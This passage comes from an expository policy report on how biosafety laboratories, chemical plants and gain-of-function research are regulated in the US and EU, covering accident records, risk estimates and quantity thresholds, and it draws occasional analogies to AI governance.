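A laboratory starts with the organism's risk group when choosing a containment level. Group 1 organisms don't make healthy adults ill. Group 2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Group 3 organisms cause serious or lethal disease for which treatment may exist. Group 4 organisms cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no treatment, and they may spread easily.

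The containment level depends on the planned work as well as the organism's risk group. Staff have to consider the procedures, including how much of the organism they will grow, whether they will use needles or infected animals, and whether any step could put the organism into the air. For example, a hospital laboratory may grow *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, from a patient's blood at BSL-2, because the quantities are small and staff can avoid making aerosols. A researcher who wants to grow several litres of the same strain and concentrate it in a centrifuge needs BSL-3, because a tube that breaks at high speed can fill the air with bacteria, and inhaled anthrax is the deadliest form.

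### The biosafety committee

The NIH Guidelines require an institution to have a biosafety committee with at least five members. At least two of them must have no other connection with the institution, so that they can represent the surrounding community. Researchers send the committee a description of the organism, the genes, the procedures and the proposed safeguards. The committee sets the containment level, checks the facilities and the staff's training, and can demand changes.

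The amount of permission depends on the hazard:

- Many routine experiments are exempt.
- Researchers may begin some low-risk work as soon as they notify the committee.
- They must wait for the committee's approval before most recombinant work with disease-causing organisms.
- They also need approval from the NIH for a few experiments, such as giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors use against it.

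The institution must report significant accidents and violations to the NIH, in some cases immediately. An amendment that took effect in September 2024 (NIH, 2024) added to the duties of committees and biosafety officers and clarified minimum containment for gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a population by biasing inheritance.

Committee members know the building and can often talk to the researcher in person, which an inspector from Washington cannot easily do. But most of them work for the institution whose grants depend on the research. The public has long been able to ask an institution for its committee's minutes. According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biological societies, the NIH began publicly posting the rosters of active committees on 1 June 2025. It now also expects institutions to post these committees' minutes.

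### Guidance, funding terms and law

The CDC and NIH manual is advisory. It becomes binding mainly when a regulation or the terms of a grant incorporate it. The NIH Guidelines are also a condition of funding, but an institution that receives NIH support for recombinant DNA research must apply them to all such research on its premises, whoever pays for it. The penalty for violating them is loss of funding. Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval.

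A company that takes no federal money can fall entirely outside this system. In *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority*, Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) found that some high-risk work in such laboratories receives no federal oversight, while other researchers face overlapping and expensive requirements. They counted at least eight programmes with responsibility for laboratory risks. They also objected that federal agencies oversee research they also fund, much as the Atomic Energy Commission once promoted the reactors it licensed.

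Snyder and colleagues, who argued for a new independent agency, pointed to Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. These countries have more unified regulation than the United States and, by the paper's account, match or exceed its research productivity. Canada licenses work with most human pathogens regardless of who funds it. The comparison doesn't prove that regulation does no harm to research, since these countries differ from the United States in many other ways, but it weakens the claim that binding rules must ruin a research sector.

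### Registration for possession

The legally binding American rule grew out of fears about terrorism. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a man with ties to white supremacists, obtained plague bacteria by mail. Prosecutors charged him with fraud because possessing the bacteria was legal. In 1996 Congress required controls on the transfer of dangerous organisms. In 2001, letters containing anthrax infected 22 people and killed five of them. Manheim and Lewis note that access to laboratory samples had made the attack possible. A 2002 law extended the controls to cover possession as well.

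The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the resulting Federal Select Agent Program. The rules for biological agents that threaten human health are in part 73 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An applicant must name the agents, the rooms, the people who will have access and the work they will do. It also needs security, biosafety and incident response plans. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, and the FBI checks each person's records. Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies similarly restrict who may use advanced internal models, possibly with security clearances.

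At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people had approval for access. Registrations normally last three years. The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024, and inspectors may arrive unannounced. The programme can suspend all or part of a registration if a violation endangers health, but it suspended none that year.

A registered laboratory needs approval before it adds a room or an agent or changes the purpose of its work. The programme approved 960 amendments in 2024, of which 551 modified existing work objectives. That is about four amendments per organisation, a workload that a small agency can handle. New registrations can take much longer, and two applications from 2019 were still pending at the start of 2024.

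Certain "restricted experiments", including some that would make an agent resistant to drugs, need separate approval. The programme received two requests for this approval in 2024, both for modified botulinum toxin, and granted them.

Whether a laboratory must register depends on the list of agents. The list is easy to apply because a laboratory usually knows which organisms it has, but somebody must first recognise a danger and add it. The 2024 list included the SARS virus of 2003 and engineered hybrids of that virus with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, but not SARS-CoV-2 itself. Laboratories also lose track of old samples. In 2014 staff at the NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox virus during a move, and since 2003 federal authorities have recorded at least 100 discoveries of listed agents at facilities not registered to hold them.

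The government must review the list every two years and can also remove agents. It removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that usually infect livestock, in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2024). Laboratories had registered these agents with the CDC more often than any others. Reported incidents may therefore fall after 2024 even if no laboratory becomes safer.

### Contained use in the European Union

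The European Union has regulated activity and release separately since 1990, when it adopted one directive on the contained use of genetically modified microorganisms and another on the deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment. The current versions are Directive 2009/41/EC and Directive 2001/18/EC, which member states carry out through national law.

Under the contained-use directive, the user assesses the risk of the work and assigns it to one of four classes. The user must notify the national authority before first using any premises for such work. After that, class 1 work, which poses little or no risk, needs no new notification. Class 2 work needs one, but if the premises already qualify for that class, the work may begin as soon as the user has notified the authority. Class 3 and 4 work requires the authority's written consent. If the premises are already approved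 for such work, the authority has 45 days to decide; otherwise it has 90. If an accident could seriously endanger people outside the premises, an emergency plan must be in place before work begins.

The release directive applies when someone plans a field trial or wants to sell a modified organism. A company that grows a dangerous engineered microbe in a sealed tank must comply with the EU's contained-use directive even if it never intends to sell the microbe. This makes the contained-use directive a closer precedent for rules on the internal use of AI than a product law is. It doesn't cover unmodified pathogens, which come under other rules, chiefly a directive that protects workers.

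### The accident record

For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched medical journals, specialist databases and online reports in three languages. They found 309 infections among laboratory staff and students, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes of a pathogen from containment. They attributed 69 percent of the infections to procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment.

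A few large events strongly affect these totals. One *Salmonella* outbreak, mostly in teaching and clinical laboratories across 38 American states, accounts for 109 of the infections. The largest escape began in 2019 at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, which had used expired disinfectant, and led to 10,528 *Brucella* infections.

In 2004 researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught SARS, although the institute's high-containment laboratory had not failed. Investigators found that staff had taken virus from that laboratory to an ordinary one, believing it was harmless, without properly checking that their inactivation method had killed it. Blacksell and colleagues list 11 cases and 747 exposures. The mother of one researcher died.

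In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, a serious illness of livestock, broke out on farms near Pirbright in England. A government-funded institute and a vaccine company shared a site there, and both worked with the virus. Contaminated wastewater leaked from old, damaged drains, and construction vehicles probably carried contaminated soil off the site. People at the site had known for years that the drains needed work but had not agreed who should pay. The agriculture ministry both licensed the site and bought research from the institute. Britain later transferred inspections to its general safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive.

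Manheim and Lewis compiled 71 events from 1975 to 2016, concentrating on pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. Some of the events were deliberate, including biological attacks and alleged human testing. The list includes the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk and the H1N1 influenza of 1977, which infected millions and which they classify as an accident, although its exact origin remains uncertain. Most of the events come from research or biodefence work, and research accidents are the most common publicly known type. The search was not systematic, and they regard their count as a lower bound, so the list is no basis for estimating how often a regulated civilian laboratory has an accident, though the worst outcomes on it are far larger than the typical ones.

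The Select Agent Program's record looks much better. In 2024 it received nine reports of losses, none of theft and 273 of "releases", a category that includes any occupational exposure, even inside the laboratory. None of the releases led to illness. Unregistered laboratories submitted 190 of the 273 release reports. Many of these laboratories test patients' samples and may not know that a listed agent is present until staff have handled it. After exposures, 876 people from unregistered laboratories and 69 from registered ones received medical checks or treatment.

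The programme reports no worker deaths from select agents in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003, but this excludes deaths from exempt strains. Malcolm Casadaban, a researcher at the University of Chicago, died in 2009 after catching plague from a weakened strain that was exempt from the regulations. He had an undiagnosed condition that overloaded his body with iron, which probably made up for the strain's main weakness. The exemption had relied on an assumption about the health of people exposed to the strain, as well as about the strain itself.

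### Underreporting and the missing denominator

Many accidents never enter these records. Manheim and Lewis explain that workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing funds and governments fear embarrassment. An earlier review confined to academic papers had found only three of their 71 events. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* adds that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. Some infections also escape notice because a worker could have caught the same disease at home.

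Stronger enforcement may improve reporting. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"* (2019) describes past reporting to the NIH as sporadic. It judges that the Select Agent Program probably hears of most incidents, because its rules are strict and the FBI helps enforce them. However, Manheim and Lewis note that the programme's reports missed several American events that had become public elsewhere. Snyder and colleagues favour reporting systems that don't punish people for honest mistakes, like those in some other industries.

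Changes in method can also change the totals greatly. A later review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, more than twice as many as Blacksell and colleagues had found for a period only about three years shorter. A wider search probably explains much of the difference, since it's unlikely that accidents suddenly became so common.

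Even a complete count of accidents would not be enough to calculate the risk of one, because researchers also need to know how much work is done with each organism, for example in hours. Nobody has those figures worldwide. Blacksell and colleagues found 251 infections with risk group 2 organisms and 39 with risk group 3. If these came from, say, 1 million and 40,000 person-years of work, the annual infection rate would be about one in 4,000 for group 2 and one in 1,000 for group 3. The rate would then be about four times as high for group 3, even though it had far fewer infections.

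The Select Agent Program's data come closer to giving a rate. At registered laboratories, 69 people needed medical attention, or about one for every 129 people with approved access. But approval doesn't show how often someone enters the laboratory, and an exposure without illness is much milder than an infection.

The same problem limits the evidence that containment works. *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025* (Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,126 incidents, of which 81 involved deaths and 148 led to outbreaks of at least five cases. In its regression models, incidents at higher-containment facilities were less likely to end badly. This is encouraging, but the analysis covers only reported incidents. If high-containment laboratories report more trivial mishaps, their average incident will look milder even if their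 safeguards add nothing. Snyder and colleagues concluded that many laboratory requirements rest on judgment and experience, with little systematic evidence about their effects.

### The proposed replacement of the NIH Guidelines

The NIH began to rewrite its system in September 2025, when it launched a biosafety modernisation initiative. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a draft policy to replace the NIH Guidelines, with comments due by 19 October. The final policy was due in the autumn under an earlier timetable from NIH (2026). In July the government had issued a separate policy on stopping high-risk life sciences research, including some gain-of-function work.

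The existing Guidelines apply to research that uses recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so they can exclude work with a dangerous natural virus while covering much safer genetic engineering. The draft policy would apply to research with biohazards more generally. Many institutions already send such research to their biosafety committees voluntarily. Granted AI (2026), a company that sells software to grant applicants, says this practice is so common that most researchers mistakenly think federal law requires it.

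According to the CITI Program (2026), which provides research training, the draft would base oversight more on risk and give biosafety committees more duties. A new centre would analyse data on incidents, and NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) includes a required template for reporting them. Standard reports would make it easier to compare accidents and find common causes. The centre could calculate accident rates only if laboratories also reported how many people work with each organism, and for how long.

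## Chemical plants from 1976: quantity thresholds and research exemptions

A laboratory's containment level depends mainly on which organism its staff handle and what they do with it. Rules for chemical plants depend on both the substance and how much of it is on the site, because a ruptured tank of chlorine can poison part of a town, while a leaking bottle can poison the people in one room. Europe and the United States adopted these site rules after large accidents. American laws on new chemicals and pesticides regulate research more lightly than production.

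### Seveso and Bhopal

On 10 July 1976 a reactor overheated at a chemical factory north of Milan. Workers had left a batch of trichlorophenol unfinished for the weekend and turned off the stirring. Another reaction began in the hot mixture, and the pressure burst a safety disc. The escaping cloud carried dioxin, a highly toxic by-product, over the town of Seveso. Nobody died immediately, but nearly 200 people, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease, and the authorities evacuated more than 700 residents. The company took more than a week to tell local officials about the dioxin.

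The European Community adopted its first "Seveso" directive in 1982. Two years later, water entered a tank holding roughly 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and the escaping gas killed thousands of people in the surrounding city. Europe tightened its directive after Bhopal and later replaced it twice. The current version is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012).

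In 1990 the US Congress ordered two sets of rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* in 1992. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which is responsible for people outside the plant, issued a list of substances in 1994 and a risk management programme in 1996.

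The dioxin released at Seveso was an unwanted by-product, and the methyl isocyanate released at Bhopal was an intermediate that the plant used to make pesticide. The Seveso directive therefore covers by-products and intermediates as well as finished products. It also covers substances that a process could foreseeably generate if it went out of control.

### The quantities that trigger the rules

The Seveso directive sets two thresholds for a substance. A site that reaches the lower one has basic duties, and a site that reaches the upper one must also produce a safety report and emergency plans. The operator counts the largest amount likely to be on the site at any one time. OSHA's thresholds in the United States apply to a single process, such as a group of connected vessels, and are mostly much lower.

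| Substance | EU lower tier (tonnes) | EU upper tier (tonnes) | OSHA (tonnes, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 | 200 | 4.5 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 | 0.68 |
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.045 |
| Methyl isocyanate | none | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Dioxins | none | 0.001 | not listed |

The Bhopal tank held more than 250 times the present European threshold for methyl isocyanate.

A site could hold many dangerous substances and stay just below the threshold for each. To prevent this, the European Parliament and Council included an addition rule. The operator divides the quantity of each substance, *q*, by its threshold, *Q*, and adds the results. The site comes under the directive if:

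*q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1*

The operator calculates separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards, and reaching 1 in any of them is enough. For example, a hypothetical site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia. Each gas is below its own lower-tier threshold. Both are toxic when inhaled, so they belong in the same health sum:

*6/10 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1*

The site is therefore in the lower tier. With the upper-tier thresholds, the sum is 6/25 + 25/200, or 0.365. If the company raised its chlorine stock to 22 tonnes, the sum would be 1.005, and the site would move to the upper tier even though both gases would still be below their own upper thresholds.

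The sum is a rough measure of danger because it ignores how strong the tanks are and how many people live nearby. But a company can calculate it from a stock list before a plant opens, and compute thresholds for AI have the same advantage.

OSHA doesn't add different toxic chemicals together in this way. The hypothetical site would still come under the American rule if all its chlorine were in one process, since 6 tonnes is almost nine times OSHA's threshold for chlorine.

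Thresholds also give companies a reason to store less of a chemical. An appendix to the OSHA standard *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR) suggests that small businesses order smaller shipments to stay below the threshold, or spread out their stock so that a leak in one place cannot cause a leak in another. A smaller stock limits how severe an accident can be, but smaller shipments mean more deliveries, and the Seveso directive excludes road and rail transport outside the site.

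A list can also omit a dangerous substance. In 2013 about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded at a depot in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. Neither American list included ammonium nitrate. The European list does, but its lower-tier threshold for ordinary fertiliser grade is 1,250 tonnes, so the directive might not have covered the depot either. The threshold for ammonium nitrate that no longer meets its specifications is only 10 tonnes. The European Union added this category after such material exploded at a factory in Toulouse, France, in 2001 and killed about 30 people at and around the site. The factory was already in the upper tier.

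### What the operator must do

Under the OSHA standard, a company first collects information on its chemicals, equipment and safe operating limits. A team then carries out a process hazard analysis to find out what could go wrong and whether the safeguards would work. At least one member must have experience with that process.

One permitted method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The team goes through the plant section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to flow, temperature and other conditions. For the Seveso reactor, "no stirring" could have led a team to ask how hot the mixture might become after shutdown, whether anyone would notice, and where the contents would go if the safety disc burst. The company must document how it resolves the team's recommendations, and a team must update the analysis at least every five years.

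The standard also requires staff to review any change before making it, unless the change is a replacement that meets the original design specification. They must consider the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The rule covers temporary changes because they can be just as dangerous. At Flixborough in England in 1974, workers removed a cracked reactor and installed a makeshift bypass pipe to keep production going. The pipe failed about two months later, causing an explosion that killed 28 people.

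The company must begin to investigate within 48 hours of any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. It must also have an emergency plan for the whole plant and audit its own compliance every three years. But it may use its own staff for the audit and keep the reports on file without sending them to OSHA. OSHA also doesn't approve the hazard analysis or individual changes in advance, whereas a reactor owner needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission for changes that fail the tests in section 50.59.

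The EPA's programme adds an analysis of the danger to neighbours. For a toxic gas, the operator assumes that the largest vessel loses its entire contents within ten minutes, and estimates how far a harmful concentration would spread. According to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the duties come in three grades:

- Program 1 has minimal duties. It covers processes with no accident that had consequences outside the site in the past five years, and no homes, schools or other public places within reach of the worst case.
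- Program 2 covers the processes that fit neither of the other grades. It requires a hazard assessment and an emergency programme but not, for instance, formal change control.
- Program 3 covers processes under the OSHA standard and those in certain industries. Its prevention duties are nearly identical to OSHA's.

The operator sends the EPA a summary of its programme, but it doesn't need the agency's approval to start.

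Europe gives the regulator a larger role before a plant opens. Under the European Parliament and Council directive, the operator of a new upper-tier site must send a safety report to the national authority before construction or operation. The report must identify possible major accidents and show that the operator has taken the measures needed to prevent them and limit their effects. The authority examines the report and gives the operator its conclusions before work begins. The directive doesn't itself require a licence, but the authority must prohibit the use of a site, including one that hasn't yet opened, if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

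The operator must also update its documents and inform the authority before making any change that could significantly affect major accident hazards. Inspectors normally visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least every three years, although an authority can set different intervals based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards.

The authorities, rather than the company, prepare an emergency plan for the area outside an upper-tier site, identify neighbouring plants where one accident could cause another, and take safety distances into account when planning new housing. The national government reports serious accidents to the European Commission. The European Parliament and Council's criteria for reporting include any death, and any fire, explosion or discharge involving at least 5 percent of a substance's upper-tier threshold (1.25 tonnes for chlorine).

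### Whether the site rules have reduced accidents

The EPA counted 147 reportable accidents among 12,396 registered facilities in 2014 and 81 among 11,510 in 2023. The annual rate fell about 41 percent, from 11.9 to 7.0 accidents per 1,000 facilities. The document gives the same accident totals for all facilities in one passage and for Program 3 alone in another, so it is unclear which facilities the totals cover.

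Even if the decline is real, it doesn't show that the rules caused it. The main duties dated from 1996 and changed little during that decade, and the EPA had no comparable group of unregulated plants. Better equipment, changes in what the plants produced or less complete reporting could also have lowered the count. A European study would face a similar problem, because the Seveso directive applies in every member state.

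American states offer a better comparison, but only for one type of rule. New Jersey requires companies to consider safer technology, such as using less hazardous chemicals or storing smaller amounts. In 2019 the EPA found that places with such rules did not have lower accident rates than the country as a whole. It later decided that New Jersey had too few accidents in the relevant industries, between zero and two a year, to support a conclusion.

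One reason for this caution is that a small state may need many years to detect even a large improvement. If a state expects two accidents a year and a new rule halves that number, the expected total over five years falls from ten to five. But even if the rule had no effect, chance alone would produce five or fewer accidents in about one of every 15 such periods.

The federal rules have kept changing despite the lack of evidence. The EPA added requirements on safer technology in 2017, removed them in 2019 and added a stronger version in 2024. In February 2026, before companies had to comply, it proposed removing most of them again. Its reasoning resembles the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's case for fewer inspections. The EPA argues that accidents have become less common, so most plants must already have effective programmes. That may be true, but the fall in accidents doesn't show which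 existing duties made the programmes effective.

The EPA also compared the cost of requiring certain refineries and chemical plants to install safer technology, about $169 million a year, with the cost of accidents at those plants, which averaged $278 million a year between 2014 and 2023. The requirement would have to prevent about 60 percent of those losses to pay for itself. But the average omits some kinds of damage and depends heavily on a few bad events. Among 43 refineries using hydrofluoric acid, six accounted for 89 percent of the accident costs. No American accident in that decade was comparable to Bhopal, so ten years of losses provide little evidence about the benefit of preventing such an accident.

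In an August 2026 briefing, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later that year.

### Lighter rules for research

Neither the Seveso directive nor the OSHA standard has a general exemption for research. Most laboratories fall outside these rules because they hold too little of any listed substance. The EPA's programme does exempt laboratories. A company need not count substances towards the threshold if they are in a laboratory supervised by a technically qualified person, but it must count those in a pilot plant, which tests a process on a larger scale.

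Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it manufactures a chemical that is new to the American market. Since 2016, the EPA has also had to decide what risks the chemical poses before manufacture can begin. The rule is activity-based because it applies when a company manufactures the chemical rather than when it sells it.

However, a company can skip the notice if it makes a chemical only in small quantities and solely for research and development, including the development of a commercial product. The EPA defines "small" as no more than the research reasonably needs and sets no limit in kilograms. The company doesn't have to apply for the exemption, but a technically qualified person must supervise the work, and the company must warn those involved of any health risks it has reason to suspect. The exemption is practical because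 nobody can test a chemical's toxicity without first making some of it.

A company that wants to try a new chemical on customers can apply for a test-marketing exemption. It must state the maximum quantity it will make, how many customers will receive the chemical, how many people may be exposed and how long the test will last. The EPA has 45 days to decide whether the test would pose an unreasonable risk, and it can add conditions. The caps vary by case, but they keep a trial from becoming full production.

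Pesticide law has a similar series of steps. A company normally needs to register a pesticide before selling it, but it needs field data to support the registration. An experimental use permit lets it collect those data, with limits on how much pesticide it uses, where, and for how long (normally one year). The company must tell the EPA immediately about any harmful effects, and the EPA can revoke the permit. Trials on no more than 10 acres of land in total for each pest generally need no permit, but treated crops must stay out of the food supply unless a legal residue limit already applies.

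These exemptions make chemical and pesticide laws an awkward precedent for strict rules on AI development, because a developer could cite them to argue that training a model is research and should be regulated more lightly.

That argument is weaker where a small experiment can cause a large accident. Unlike a few grams of a new solvent, which cannot poison a city, a small amount of bacteria can multiply. The EPA's rules make this distinction. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the small-quantity research exemption covers genetically engineered microorganisms only in contained work. A company planning an outdoor trial must usually apply at least 60 days ahead and wait for approval. The EPA also requires 90 days' notice before outdoor tests of certain engineered microbial pesticides, even on plots smaller than 10 acres.

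## Gain-of-function research from 2011: review by expected result

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Regulators worry about experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier or help it spread. A list of organisms cannot easily cover a virus that does not exist yet, so since 2012 the American government has tried to identify these experiments in advance by what they are likely to produce. It has rewritten its rules several times, and in July 2026 it banned federal funding for the most dangerous kind.

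### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams announced that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets through the air. Ferrets catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The NIH had helped fund both projects.

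The experiments were already finished, so the government's biosecurity advisory board could only discuss whether journals should publish them. It first recommended leaving out some details. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), that compromise fell through, and the members had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all. In March 2012 they supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Withholding the papers might have made the work harder to copy, but it couldn't have prevented an accident in the laboratories that already held the viruses.

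Anthony Fauci, who then led the NIH's infectious disease institute, defended the research in 2012, arguing that a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature than in a laboratory and that scientists had to stay ahead of that threat. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longtime opponent of such experiments, replies in *The Fauci factor* that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand and that virologists have never successfully predicted a pandemic.

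Influenza researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of H5N1 work for about a year, until January 2013. During the pause, in March 2012, the federal government adopted a first policy. It required extra review only for experiments that involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and were expected to produce one of seven listed effects, such as making an agent easier to transmit. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes two more sets of federal rules that followed in February 2013.

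### The 2014 funding pause

In the summer of 2014, staff at the CDC may have been exposed to live anthrax, and the agency found that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a sample with H5N1. That October the White House paused new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through the respiratory route. It also asked researchers who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects at first, and the NIH later let roughly half of them resume.

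Whether the pause covered an experiment depended on what officials expected the experiment to produce. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes an NIH committee that judged a set of coronavirus experiments "technically not covered" by the pause. The researchers planned to build a new strain with a SARS gene that helps the virus infect people. One committee member thought that adding a single gene should be acceptable. But a single gene can change how well a virus infects people, so the number of genes added is a poor guide to the danger. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against this research, so its account may not be neutral.

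### How two estimates came to differ by a factor of millions

During the pause the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby tried to calculate the danger. They published their estimate in the journal *mBio* in December 2014. It applies to one year of work with a transmissible and virulent influenza strain in one BSL-3 laboratory, and its structure resembles a path through a reactor's event tree:

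*expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it starts a pandemic × number of people infected × share of them who die*

The estimated chance of a laboratory infection came from records of American BSL-3 laboratories that worked with select agents, which are organisms that labs must register with the federal government to possess. These laboratories had reported four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year.

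An infected worker doesn't always start a pandemic. Many people with influenza infect nobody else, so an outbreak that begins with one person often dies out by itself, and health authorities may stop one that doesn't. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic at 5 to 60 percent, a range they took from mathematical models of such outbreaks.

The estimate of how many people would be infected came from earlier influenza pandemics, which infected roughly a quarter to a little over a third of the world's population. The assumed death rate among those infected ranged from 1 to 60 percent, because nobody could know how lethal a new strain would be. The upper figure is close to the death rate among confirmed H5N1 cases.

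The table below repeats the calculation for a world population of 7 billion, with 30 percent as a round figure for the share infected.

| Factor | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Infection starts a pandemic | 5% | 60% |
| Pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| People infected | 2.1 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Share of them who die | 1% | 60% |
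| Deaths if a pandemic happens | 21 million | 1.26 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,100 | about 1.5 million |

These results are close to the published range of 2,000 to 1.4 million. They are averages over many hypothetical years, almost all with no deaths and a very few with a catastrophe.

Fouchier replied in the same journal in early 2015. He objected that the infection rate came from laboratories unlike his own, and that the reported infections involved bacteria or a fungus, not viruses. His laboratory had stronger containment than an ordinary BSL-3 laboratory, a small, highly trained staff, vaccination, antiviral drugs and quarantine plans. He added that a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread well between people. He concluded that an infection acquired in his laboratory would spread to anyone else less than once in 33 billion years.

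Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply one pandemic every 830 to 10,000 laboratory-years, so the gap is a factor of about 3 million to 40 million. Most of it comes from differences in the estimated chances that a laboratory infection occurs and that it spreads, since the number of deaths in a pandemic doesn't affect how often one occurs.

The absence of viral infections explains little of this gap. If the chance of a viral infection were 0.15 percent per laboratory-year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 2,044 laboratory-years. The record therefore can't rule out a rate almost as high as the 0.2 percent that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. It is even less informative about viral infections because many of those laboratories didn't work with viruses.

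The special safeguards have to provide nearly all the remaining reduction in risk. Seven safeguards that each stop nine accidents out of ten would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 million, but only if they fail independently. Quarantine and antiviral drugs, for instance, both depend on someone noticing the exposure. Suppose each fails in one case out of ten when staff know about the exposure. If staff always know, both fail in 1 percent of cases. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, both fail in about 11 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01).

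The 2004 SARS accident in Beijing had such a common cause. Staff mistakenly believed the virus was dead, which made several barriers useless at once.

Fouchier was probably right that a good influenza laboratory is safer than the average in Lipsitch and Inglesby's data. But no laboratory has enough experience to demonstrate a rate anywhere near one in 33 billion years, so his figure depends on multiplying judgments about safeguards. The possible death toll is also so large that even if the risk were 1,000 times lower than in the table, the expected toll would be between 2 and 1,500 deaths per laboratory-year.

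Neither estimate includes the benefits of the research. A funding agency would also need to know how many lives the results might save, and whether safer experiments could provide the same information. Public health laboratories check new bird flu samples for mutations identified in the ferret studies, but it is much harder to say how many infections this has prevented.

### Three projects under the 2017 framework

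The government ended the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, adopted a new review framework. The framework applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These were pathogens that had been made more transmissible or virulent and were likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The framework excluded natural pathogens, as well as strains that researchers made while developing vaccines or monitoring outbreaks.

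The funding agency first decided whether a proposal might meet this definition. If so, a committee at the department applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question as well, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. The committee then advised the agency, which made the funding decision. A dangerous experiment could therefore go ahead if its expected benefits were large enough.

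The committee reviewed only three projects in about four years. In 2018 it approved two influenza projects, one from Kawaoka's laboratory and one involving Fouchier's. The public learned of these approvals the following year from a news article in *Science*.

The number may be small because few experiments met the definition, not because the review was too weak. But the NIH made most of the initial decisions about its own grants, and outsiders couldn't check which proposals it had considered but not referred. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that HHS told other federal bodies how many higher-risk projects it had and how it managed their risks, but did not share this more widely.

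The definition also left out pathogens that kill only a small share of the people they infect. COVID-19 showed that such a pathogen can still kill millions if it spreads easily. In 2022 the biosecurity advisory board proposed extending review to pathogens with lower death rates, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in *The New York Times*.

The same year, an experiment at Boston University showed how hard it can be to define an enhancement. Researchers combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of SARS-CoV-2. The new virus killed 80 percent of infected mice, while the early strain killed all the mice it infected and Omicron killed none, so whether the virus counted as enhanced depended on which of the two it was compared with. The university denied that this was gain-of-function research, and the NIH questioned why it hadn't been notified beforehand.

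Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) reports another objection, that the rules didn't apply to research without government funding. Karmella Haynes, a member of the advisory board, agreed that a policy that applied broadly would be ideal but thought enforcing it was outside the board's remit.

### The 2024 policy and Executive Order 14292

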